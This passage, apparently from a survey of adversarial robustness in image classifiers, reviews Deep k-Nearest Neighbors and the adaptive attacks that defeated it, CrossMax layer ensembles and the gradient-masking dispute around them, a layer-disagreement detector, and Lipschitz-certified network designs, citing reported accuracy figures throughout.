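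Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from the representations of the altered images. Pictures from lower layers looked more like the source, and pictures from higher layers looked more like the guide. When the attack targeted the third convolutional layer, the picture from that layer mixed the two.

At the last hidden layer, the altered images were hard to tell from ordinary ones. Of the altered images, 71% had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, not counting the guide itself. A defence that checked only this layer would accept most of them, so any useful check has to include earlier layers.

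The experiments also give some support to the idea that attackers exploit nonlinearity. When Sabour and colleagues attacked a linear approximation of the network at the source image, the resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. FGSM can often push an image across a class boundary with a single linear step, but copying a whole representation seems to require switching many units on and off. In the first convolutional layer, 78% of the units active for either the source or its altered version were active for both. That share fell to 60% in the third layer, 33% in the fifth and 12% in the last hidden layer.

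This ability doesn't depend on training. In a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, a limit of 10 steps again brought the last hidden layer to within 12% of the original distance. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the structure of deep networks may be partly responsible.

The method was less reliable on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. For some of them, the researchers had to raise the limit so far that traces of the guide became visible. Papernot and McDaniel later tested their own defence on images of this kind.

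### From neighbours to credibility

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) starts with the neighbour vote described earlier, using 75 neighbours at every layer. To save time, Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search that compares the input with only a limited set of candidates.

For each possible class j, DkNN counts how many of these neighbours disagree:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j.

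This count is the nonconformity of x with class j. Whether a given count is unusually high depends on the dataset, so DkNN compares it with counts from a calibration set of labelled images that took no part in training. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 such images for handwritten digits and house numbers and 850 for traffic signs. For each calibration image, DkNN computes the nonconformity with its correct label. The p-value of class j is then

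p(j) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j).

DkNN predicts the class with the highest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility, which is high only when the training data support the predicted class. It also reports a confidence, equal to 1 minus the second-highest p-value, which is high when no other class is plausible.

Suppose a network has three layers, DkNN takes five neighbours at each, and the only classes are "panda" and "bus". Ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The table compares a clean panda image with two altered versions, both of which the network itself labels "bus".

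| | Clean panda | Small change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 neighbours | 4 pandas, 1 bus | 4 pandas, 1 bus | 4 pandas, 1 bus |
| Layer 2 neighbours | 5 pandas | 5 pandas | 2 pandas, 3 buses |
| Layer 3 neighbours | 5 pandas | 5 buses | 5 buses |
| Nonconformity with "panda" | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Nonconformity with "bus" | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| p("panda") | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| p("bus") | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
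| Prediction | panda | panda | bus |
| Credibility | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After the small change, DkNN still returns the right class, because the first two layers outweigh the third. After the larger change, it returns "bus" with a confidence of 0.9 but a credibility of 0.2, so a user who rejects predictions with credibility below 0.5 would reject this one.

A class's p-value never rises as its nonconformity grows, so apart from ties, DkNN predicts the class with the most neighbours over all layers combined, even if some layers disagree. In the last column, four of the five neighbours at layer 1 are pandas, but they only lower the credibility, without changing the predicted class.

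### Why the first layer should be hard to fool

Papernot and McDaniel expected that an attacker would have to change an image visibly to fool DkNN, because an image whose first-layer edges and colours match those of a school bus should look something like a school bus.

We can make this argument more exact for a single nearest neighbour and ordinary Euclidean distance. Suppose that, at some layer, the nearest training image of the correct class is at distance a, the nearest image of any other class is at distance b, and the layers up to this point amplify a change by at most K. A perturbation of l2 norm r moves the representation by at most K r. It can therefore increase the first distance to at most a + K r and reduce the second to no less than b − K r. The nearest neighbour can't change class unless

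r ≥ (b − a) / (2K).

For the pixels themselves, K is 1, so if a is 6 and b is 10, the attacker needs a perturbation with an l2 norm of at least 2. Deeper layers can have a much larger K, so the same gap between a and b offers less protection there.

For the argument to hold, b must also be larger than a. This isn't true for the many CIFAR-10 photographs whose nearest neighbour in raw pixels has the wrong class, so an attacker doesn't need to change them at all. An early layer therefore protects an image only if it keeps K small and already separates the classes fairly well.

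### Attacks that ignore the check

Papernot and McDaniel first tested DkNN with three standard attacks on the underlying network. Two of these, FGSM and BIM, could change each pixel value by up to 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN house numbers and 0.1 on traffic signs.

| Images | Classifier | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
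| MNIST | DkNN | 99.1% | 54.9% | 16.8% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Network | 90.6% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| SVHN | DkNN | 90.9% | 28.6% | 17.9% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Network | 93.4% | 12.3% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Traffic signs | DkNN | 93.6% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 74.5% |

The check barely reduced accuracy on clean images and recovered most of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack. That attack makes the smallest change it can find, so its images are barely across the network's decision boundary. The 94.4% result on MNIST shows that such a change is usually too small to change the outcome of the neighbour vote, but not how much larger it would have to be.

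BIM, which changes the input by the full amount allowed, reduced DkNN's accuracy to below 18% on all three datasets, even though it doesn't take the neighbours into account. Papernot and McDaniel suggested that BIM's perturbations contain some real characteristics of the wrong class.

The DkNN paper puts more weight on credibility than on accuracy. For most of the altered traffic signs, DkNN's credibility was below 0.5, while the softmax often gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. Credibility was also low for unusual but non-adversarial inputs. It averaged 9% for MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees and 6% for images of letters, compared with softmax probabilities of 31% and 33%. Low credibility is therefore a sign that an input is unlike the training data, whether or not it was attacked.

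### Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the check, using the objective from Sabour and colleagues. For each test image, they chose a guide image from another class, the one with the most similar first-layer representation. They then altered the test image to try to match the guide's first-layer representation, expecting the later layers' representations to match too.

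The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a limit of 0.1. All the altered images they displayed were either ambiguous or showed the wrong digit. They concluded, as they had predicted, that an attacker has to change what a person sees to change the first layer's neighbours.

Some of these visible changes may come from the design of the attack. An attack that copies the edges of a particular 3 onto an 8 will tend to draw a 3, even if fooling DkNN doesn't require such a close match. To fool DkNN, an attack only needs enough of the input's neighbours, counted over all layers, to belong to the wrong class. The judgement about what people would see also came from looking at examples, without testing how viewers classified them.

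The attack's success rate on SVHN is also high for a defended model, even if many of the altered images were ambiguous. Papernot and McDaniel responded that a limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of an adversarial example, because it allows images that a person can no longer classify either. That is a reasonable argument against counting every misclassified image as a failure of the defence, but a better attack might still succeed with less visible changes.

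### Targeting all the layers together

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the MNIST version of DkNN and attacked it with an objective closer to its decision rule. They selected a group of training images from another class and tried to alter the digit so that these images would count as its neighbours. A training image either counts as a neighbour or doesn't, so the exact count has no useful gradient. The objective therefore used a smooth approximation of the count, summed over all layers.

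Their DkNN classified 98.83% of clean digits correctly. The table compares their attack with their version of the 2018 adaptive attack. The last two columns are averages over the successful adversarial examples.

| Objective | Limit | DkNN accuracy | l2 norm of the change | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one image at the first layer | l-infinity, 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Gain neighbours at all layers | l-infinity, 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
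| Match one image at the first layer | l2, about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Gain neighbours at all layers | l2, about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

With an l-infinity limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. The low success rate on MNIST in 2018 was therefore due in large part to the weakness of the first-layer attack, which made DkNN look much stronger than it was.

Under the l2 limit, the attack often changed a digit in a meaningful way, for example by thinning the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. Under the l-infinity limit, it usually spread the change over the whole image, and a person would still see the same digit. In both groups, a few images may have changed class for a person too, such as a 4 whose top had closed to resemble a 9. So fooling DkNN sometimes requires changing the digit a person sees, but not in general.

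Sitawarin and Wagner then tried rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1. This lowered accuracy on clean digits to 91.15% and still let through 28% of the adversarial examples at a limit of 0.2 and 43% of those at 0.3. The attack didn't try to raise credibility, so one that did might get more examples through.

The way DkNN defines credibility determines how many clean images it rejects. Clean test images resemble the calibration images, so the correct class gets a p-value below 0.1 for at most about 10% of them, and below 0.5 for at most about half. Ties can make the actual share smaller. A defender who raises the cut-off to catch more attacks should therefore expect to reject more clean images, almost in proportion to the cut-off, however good the network is.

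Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, found the same problem at a higher cut-off. A credibility threshold of 0.5 rejected 71.42% of their adversarial digits but also 47.54% of the clean ones. Their attack targeted a small network trained to reproduce the proportions of neighbours in each class. On MNIST, the attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to about 6% with perturbations averaging about 1.5 in l2 norm, less than half the average for Sitawarin and Wagner's attack under the 0.2 limit. On SVHN, it reduced DkNN's accuracy to 10.23%, compared with 17.9% for plain BIM.

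### When the first layer is right but outvoted

The early layers may still have resisted these attacks, even though DkNN as a whole did not. Sitawarin and Wagner showed the five nearest neighbours, at each of four layers, for a 6 that their attacks turned into a 5. The altered digits' neighbours were still mostly 6s at the first layer, but they were mostly 5s at later layers and almost all 5s at the last. The attack could succeed without changing most of the first-layer neighbours because the other three layers supplied three quarters of all the neighbours.

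Their attacks on a nearest-neighbour vote on raw pixels also suggest that early features of digits are hard to change. This vote got 95.74% of clean digits right, about three points fewer than DkNN. Under an attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.2, it got 85.14% right, compared with 17.44% for DkNN. When the attack minimised the l2 norm with no fixed limit, successful perturbations had an average norm of 6.57 against the pixel vote and 2.16 against DkNN.

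Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that the l-infinity limit was a poor match for a vote based on Euclidean distance, but a later, stronger attack had similar results. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced the accuracy of a pixel vote on MNIST from 95.5% to 70.5% by changing each pixel by up to 60 of the 255 steps, or 0.235. On the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, which are harder to classify from pixels, the same limit reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 41.2%.

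For digits, the later layers made DkNN more accurate on clean images but much easier to attack. A stricter rule could reject every input whose first-layer neighbours don't match the predicted class. On MNIST, it would probably reject only a few percent of clean digits. If the first layer is as hard to attack as the pixel vote was, the attacker would then need much larger changes. This rule would fit Papernot and McDaniel's argument best, but DkNN doesn't use it.

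### Neighbours of photographs

A veto would wrongly reject far more clean inputs if they were photographs, because the early-layer neighbours of a photograph often have the wrong class. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, took a separate neighbour vote at each block of a VGG16 trained normally on CIFAR-10. From block to block, the vote became more accurate on clean photographs and less accurate on attacked ones, so the early layers that resist the attack are also the least useful for identifying the class.

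DkNN using the third and fourth of the five blocks gave no protection against PGD with a limit of 8/255. It got 0.06% of the photographs right, the same as the network without the check. Wang and colleagues changed this setup by training the network adversarially and letting DkNN search for neighbours among altered training images as well as clean ones.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
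|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| Normal network with DkNN | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| Normal network with DkNN and altered neighbours | 85.96% | 13.10% |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| Adversarially trained network with DkNN | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| Adversarially trained network with DkNN and altered neighbours | 78.44% | 50.48% |

Adversarial training produced most of the improvement. Altered neighbours added 13 points on the normal network but fewer than four on the adversarially trained one. The attack targeted only the network's final output, so the figures for DkNN are probably too high.

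*ASK* fills part of this gap with an attack that lowers an image's similarity to its neighbours of the correct class, relative to neighbours of other classes. Wang and colleagues applied it to DkNN on the third and fourth blocks of an adversarially trained VGG16. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 41%. Two earlier attacks, both designed for neighbour votes, had left accuracy at 54.85% (Sitawarin and Wagner's) and 54.1% (AdvKNN), so tests with them had overestimated DkNN's robustness by at least 13 points.

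The network's own output was 31.65% accurate under PGD, so the check may have added about nine points. A stronger attack on either classifier could change that difference. The photographs on which the neighbour attack failed were mostly typical of their class. For 87% of them, all 50 nearest neighbours of the clean version had the right label, compared with 23% of those on which the attack succeeded.

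Attacking two blocks together was hardly more difficult than attacking one. An attack on the third block alone reduced the accuracy of that block's neighbours to 35.1%, and an attack on the fourth alone reduced the accuracy of its neighbours to 36.7%. Attacking both at once reduced these accuracies to 38.6% and 37.1%. If the same held for the earliest blocks, making the layers agree would be only slightly harder for the attacker.

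Wang and colleagues also added the attack's objective to ordinary adversarial training at the fourth block. This raised DkNN's accuracy under the neighbour attack from 41% to 45.9%. It also raised the accuracy of the network's own output under PGD from 31.65% to 40.36%, so the check added only about half as much as before. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, the training raised DkNN's accuracy by 1.3 points.

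Sitawarin and Wagner's defence in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) also uses a neighbour vote, but they measured its robustness by the size of the perturbation needed to fool it. They reported an average l2 perturbation of 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10. They also calculated a guaranteed minimum for a version that uses a single neighbour and a network with a limited Lipschitz constant.

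*ASK* has the most direct test of early layers on photographs. Wang and colleagues took neighbours from different combinations of blocks in the adversarially trained VGG16 and attacked each combination.

| Blocks that supply neighbours | Accuracy with 5 neighbours per block | Accuracy with 10 neighbours per block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 41.5% | 41.7% |
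| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 41.5% | 41.3% |
| All five | 40.1% | 40.7% |

Adding the third block helped, but adding the first two changed accuracy by less than a point. If early features severely limited the attacker, we would expect including them to clearly improve accuracy. This network had already gone through adversarial training, which may have left less for its early layers to contribute. Many photographs may also have kept the same early-layer neighbours under attack, but too many of those neighbours may have had wrong labels even before the attack to correct the later blocks.

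## Does combining the predictions of many layers stop them?

DkNN pools the neighbours from every layer, and attackers beat it by perturbing an input until enough of those neighbours belong to another class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead pooled the predictions of linear classifiers. In their ResNet-152, an attack on one layer rarely fooled the classifiers on distant layers, so they reasoned that if the network's answer depended on many layers, an attacker would have to fool many of them with a single perturbation. They presented the defence at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and other researchers soon disputed its robustness.

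### Four copies of the image and a classifier at each layer

The defence first makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It scales them to the same size and stacks them, so the first layer receives 12 numbers for each pixel position instead of 3. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see less sharply away from the centre of vision. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which should remove much of a fine-grained perturbation from the smaller copies.

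They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on these stacks, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They then needed a way to combine the classifiers. If we average their scores, one layer with a very large score for the wrong class can outweigh all the others.

Their alternative, CrossMax, borrows from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

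1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, and return the class with the highest median.

To combine the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest value instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones. The example below has only three layers, so it uses the median. In it, an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the late layer produces a very high score for "car".

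| Layer | Scores (dog, cat, car) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (3, 2, 1) | (0, −1, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Middle | (4, 1, 0) | (0, −3, −4) | (0, −2, −4) |
| Late | (2, 1, 12) | (−10, −11, 0) | (−10, −10, 0) |

The average scores are 3 for dog, 1.3 for cat and 4.3 for car, so averaging returns "car". The medians after step 2 are 0, −2 and −2, so CrossMax returns "dog". Raising the late layer's car score from 12 to 100 wouldn't change the medians, so the attacker has to change a second layer's prediction as well.

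Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used CrossMax to combine ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks. Under attack with a limit of 4/255, the combination was 22% accurate with both subtractions, 4% with neither, and 0% with the two subtractions in the opposite order.

### The claimed robustness

They tested the full defence with a version of AutoAttack designed for models with random components, using a perturbation limit of 8/255. None of the networks in the first four rows had been adversarially trained.

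| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions, final output only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| Four resolutions, layers combined | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Four resolutions, three late stages of one training run combined | 67.97% | 47.66% |
| Three networks combined, each with its layers combined | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Best adversarially trained model in the RobustBench ranking at the time | 73.71% | 42.67% |

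A little adversarial training raised the figures for the three combined networks to 78.13% and 51.28%. If the results were right, combining the predictions of a network's layers could provide most of the benefit of adversarial training, and using both would beat every published model.

The third row shows that combining copies of one network, saved in the last three passes through the training data, added about 27 points on CIFAR-10, more than combining the layers did. This is odd because such copies should be very similar, so we would expect a perturbation that fools one to fool the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found the result somewhat surprising.

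The CIFAR-10 test also used only 128 images, like the others here, so a result near 72% has a standard error of about four points. The paper lists lower accuracies for the three combined networks after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks: 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The headline figures are probably higher because the finished adversarial images were fed back to the network, which then drew new random noise and shifts. The lower CIFAR-100 figure would have put the defence behind the best adversarially trained model.

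### An attack that takes the defence into account

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code. In the corrected results from 2025, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They used 100 test images, so these figures are uncertain by a few points, far less than the drops. They concluded that the defence's randomness and CrossMax had masked its gradients.

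Randomness hinders the attacker because the network receives a slightly different image on every run. The gradient from one run depends partly on that run's noise and shifts, so a step in that direction may not help on the next run. An attacker can average the gradients over many runs to find a direction that works for most of them. RobustBench normally doesn't accept defences with random components, because they often make attacks harder to compute without making the network much more robust.

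In the dog example, CrossMax gives the dog a combined score of exactly 0, because in the early and middle layers it is the dog's score minus itself, so no small change to the image can move it. The car's combined score of −2 comes entirely from the early layer, so its gradient carries no information about the middle layer, even if the middle layer would be much easier to fool. When CrossMax takes the third-highest value across many layers, a class gets a combined score of exactly 0 if at least three layers rank it first.

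An attacker can avoid this by ignoring CrossMax during the search. For instance, they could raise the car's score relative to the dog's in every layer at once, which gives a usable gradient from each layer, and then use the resulting image against the complete defence.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested different CrossMax variants for gradient masking and took the results as evidence that it was very unlikely. In hindsight, the jump from 4% to 22% with the ten ResNet-18 networks looks more like a sign of masking, because the networks were the same and only the arithmetic applied to their scores had changed. CrossMax does change some decisions, so part of the gain could have been real, but a gradient-based test can't measure how much.

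### The mistake in the first version

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reported a robust accuracy near zero, which was too low. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a bug in the attack code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's perturbation to 8/255, but it measured this from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total could grow by another 8/255 each round. When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a colour value was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the photograph with noise. The researchers confirmed the mistake, and the 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack.

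Fort objected that even a correct attack on the released code is weak evidence about the best version of the defence. The code was a quick demonstration, and Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues didn't test the larger or adversarially trained models. When Fort attacked a version that used 54 layers of the ResNet-152, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This figure is preliminary and comes from one of the defence's designers, and a stronger attack could lower it. It is also far below the 48% in the original paper. But an undefended network would be close to 0%, so the defence may well provide some real robustness.

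He also questioned whether every successful attack was a failure of the defence. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Like the network, they mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. An adversarial example is usually defined as one that keeps its true class, so images like these shouldn't count against the defence. But CIFAR images are tiny and can be hard to recognise, the list limited the audience's answers, and two images are too few to show how common such cases are.

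In his master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) ran further experiments with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's implementation. He found the approach promising, but concluded that robustness without the drawbacks of adversarial training was not yet achievable.

### Rejecting images when the layers disagree

A defender can also use disagreement between layers to reject an image, without trying to recover its class. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* does this with two scores and needs only clean images to set up.

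The first score, Recovery Testing, uses small networks trained to reconstruct the representations of earlier layers from the last hidden layer. Suppose an attack makes a dog look like a cat only in the last few layers. The reconstruction of a middle layer will then tend to resemble a cat's representation, while the real one is still close to a dog's, and the reconstruction error will be large. If the detector reconstructs n layers, the score is

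RT = ( log n − H ) · log( average error ),

where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Three errors of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, because H is then log 3. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 have the same average but give about 0.51. The score is therefore sensitive to errors concentrated in a few layers, which fits the paper's assumption that attacks cause a few large shifts.

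The last step, from the final hidden layer to the class scores, can't be reconstructed from a later layer because there is none. Logit-layer Testing covers this step by applying up to six mild transformations to the image. The transformations are trained on clean images to alter the hidden layers but barely change the prediction. If the prediction for a new image changes a lot compared with its hidden layers, the image gets a high score. The score also rises when the network's confidence in its prediction is low.

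To combine the scores, the detector finds each score's percentile among the scores of clean images, converts it to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and adds the squares of these values. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious, as well as unusually high ones. The defender chooses a threshold that flags a set share of clean images, such as 5%. In one test, a threshold meant to flag 5% flagged 5.58% of new images. If the images differ from those used for calibration, the detector can flag many more until someone recalibrates the threshold.

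The detector was close to perfect against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. One measure of detection is the chance that a random altered image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combined score reached 99.85% under FGSM, 99.99% under AutoAttack and 95.95% under Square Attack, compared with 61.55%, 52.12% and 59.46% for DkNN's nearest-neighbour check.

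### When the attacker knows about the detector

An informed attacker has to fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low at the same time. *A Few Large Shifts* tests two attacks that try to do this. Orthogonal-PGD chooses its steps so that progress against one of them does not undo progress against the other. The second attack combines both goals in a single objective,

minimise −loss(x + δ) + λ · score(x + δ),

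where λ sets the weight on avoiding detection. Ranking an image's score among those of clean images gives no useful gradient, so this attack replaces such steps with smooth approximations when it computes the gradient.

The table covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and counts those on which the attack failed. An attack fails if the network still returns the right class or the detector flags the image.

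| Attack | Limit | 5% of clean images flagged | 50% of clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD | 0.01 | 75.40% | 99.58% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| Combined objective | 8/255 | 20.72–23.39% | 68.53–74.83% |

The attack with the combined objective therefore succeeded on more than three quarters of the images at the usual limit of 8/255 and a tolerable false-alarm rate. The results in the right-hand column look better only because the detector also rejects half of all clean images. Other detectors did no better at 8/255. BEYOND, which uses a separate pretrained network to compare transformed copies of an image, stopped 13.80% of Orthogonal-PGD attacks at 5% false alarms, and the other four detectors in the comparison stopped none.

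*A Few Large Shifts* includes a check for gradient masking with SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients. With 1,000 queries per image, SimBA reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 5.54%, while the network with the detector stayed at 97.62%. But SimBA used only the classifier's output and did nothing to avoid detection, so the result can't rule out masking in the detector. The paper lists stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

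Together with an adversarially trained classifier, the detector stopped over 93% of the attacks with the combined objective at a 5% false alarm rate. This is surprisingly high. PGD at the same limit made Bakiskan and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet misclassify about 42% of the images it originally got right. If the classifier here was similarly robust, the detector must have caught about 85% of the attacks that fooled the classifier, although it caught few such attacks when it protected a normal network. The classifier may have forced the attack to make changes that are easier to detect, or the attack may have balanced its two goals badly.

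### One perturbation for many layers

Even if a perturbation made for one layer often fails to fool another, a single perturbation that fools both may not be hard to make. Suppose the classifier at each layer changes its prediction once the image has moved by 0.1 in a particular direction, and these directions are all perpendicular. A perturbation aimed at one layer then has no effect on the others. But an attacker can add the perturbations together, and the sum fools all n layers. Its l2 norm is only 0.1 × √n, which is 0.17 for three layers and 0.73 for 54.

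On CIFAR-10, a norm of 0.73 corresponds to a typical change of about 3.4 out of 255 steps in each colour value, well under the usual limit of 8. Checking 54 layers instead of one therefore makes the attacker's task about seven times harder, not 54 times, and that is the best case for the defender unless the layers conflict. Real layers build on the same earlier layers, so their directions probably overlap, which makes a joint attack easier. Wang and colleagues found little extra difficulty in fooling the neighbour votes of two blocks at once.

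Combining separate networks doesn't guarantee protection either. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that receive images through several vision encoders. When an attack targeted the whole system, the weakest encoder limited the system's robustness, including under stronger attacks. An ordinary combination of encoders has no rule like CrossMax to limit the influence of one bad member, so the result is more a reason for caution about combining models in general than a test of voting.

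The attacker's task becomes much harder if the directions oppose each other, because a step that fools one part of the system then undoes progress against another. *A Few Large Shifts* found some opposition on 1,000 successfully attacked images. The gradient for causing a misclassification and the gradient for lowering the Recovery Testing score had a median cosine of −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. The attack with the combined objective still beat the detector on most images. Even when the gradients conflict at one point, another perturbation within the limit can achieve both goals.

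## Can layers be built that cannot move an input far?

If a network's layers turn a small change to a photograph into a large one, we can try to build layers that cannot. We do this by limiting the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can enlarge any change. When we know an upper bound on this constant for a whole network, we can calculate a distance around each image within which no attack can change the prediction, so we don't have to guess what the best adaptive attack would be.

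### From a margin to a guaranteed distance

Let L be the l2 Lipschitz constant of the map from pixels to scores. As in the 100-pixel network, a perturbation of l2 norm r can't change the prediction as long as

r < margin / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius of the image. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used this condition to certify deep networks. The √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the winning score by some amount a and raise another score by b. Since a² + b² is at most (L r)², the gap between the two scores shrinks by a + b, which is at most √2 L r. If we measure changes to pixels and scores by the l-infinity norm, both scores can change by the full L r, and the √2 becomes a 2.

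With a margin of 1 and an L of 1, the certified radius is 0.71. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each have a combined limit of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which reduces the certified radius for the same margin to about 0.0007, less than a fifth of one step in a single colour value. The product of the layers' constants usually overstates the real amplification, but the certified radius must be calculated from a proven limit.

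Lowering L is useless if the margin falls in proportion. Dividing all the scores of the ten-layer network by 1,024 lowers L to 1 but leaves the certified radius at 0.0007, because the margin also shrinks by a factor of 1,024. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A classifier with an L of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

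A certified radius guarantees that the prediction stays the same within that radius, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a stated value. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

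### Layers with a constant of 1

Most designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which keeps the constant of the whole network at or below 1. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this often shrinks useful differences. If a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, the division turns these factors into 1 and 0.5. Ten such layers in a row can shrink a difference in the weaker direction to about a thousandth of its size, and the margin shrinks with it.

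An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it only rotates or reflects its input, which leaves every length unchanged. Multiplying the layers' constants then also gives a much tighter limit, since no layer has a most-stretched direction that might fail to line up with the next layer's.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) was an early attempt to train such layers. It added a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W,

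(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. The networks were about as accurate on clean images as the best of the time and notably more accurate on adversarial ones. But as Brau and colleagues explain, driving the penalty to zero after every training step would be too expensive, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. Small deviations add up. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.02 have a combined limit of about 2.7.

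Later designs make the weights orthogonal by construction. One method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and sets the layer's weights to the matrix exponential W = exp(θ − θᵀ). In the 2 × 2 case, θ − θᵀ has one free number, which is the angle of the rotation W, so W remains a rotation however training changes θ. BRONet (2025) instead builds W as a reflection, which reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of θ's columns and keeps the rest.

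Convolutions are harder to handle because making the small table of weights orthogonal doesn't make the convolution preserve lengths. BRONet converts the image into spatial frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, but this takes a lot of computation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build *LipNeXt* without convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

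To train the matrices, Hu and colleagues multiply each one by a small rotation at every step. They approximate the rotation with a few terms of a series and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This takes little enough computation that they could train networks with up to two billion parameters.

Some standard components don't fit into such a network. Batch normalisation can enlarge differences when it divides by the standard deviation, so *LiST* (2026) only subtracts the average. Transformers are a bigger problem because an attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its amplification has no upper limit. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certifiable vision transformer based on shifts. It beat two earlier Lipschitz-bounded models under AutoAttack on a reduced version of ImageNet. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified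 radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why ReLU is a poor fit

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it preserves the guarantee. But it deletes changes in inactive units, including changes that separate one class from another. An ordinary network can make up for this with larger weights in later layers, which isn't possible when every layer has a constant of 1.

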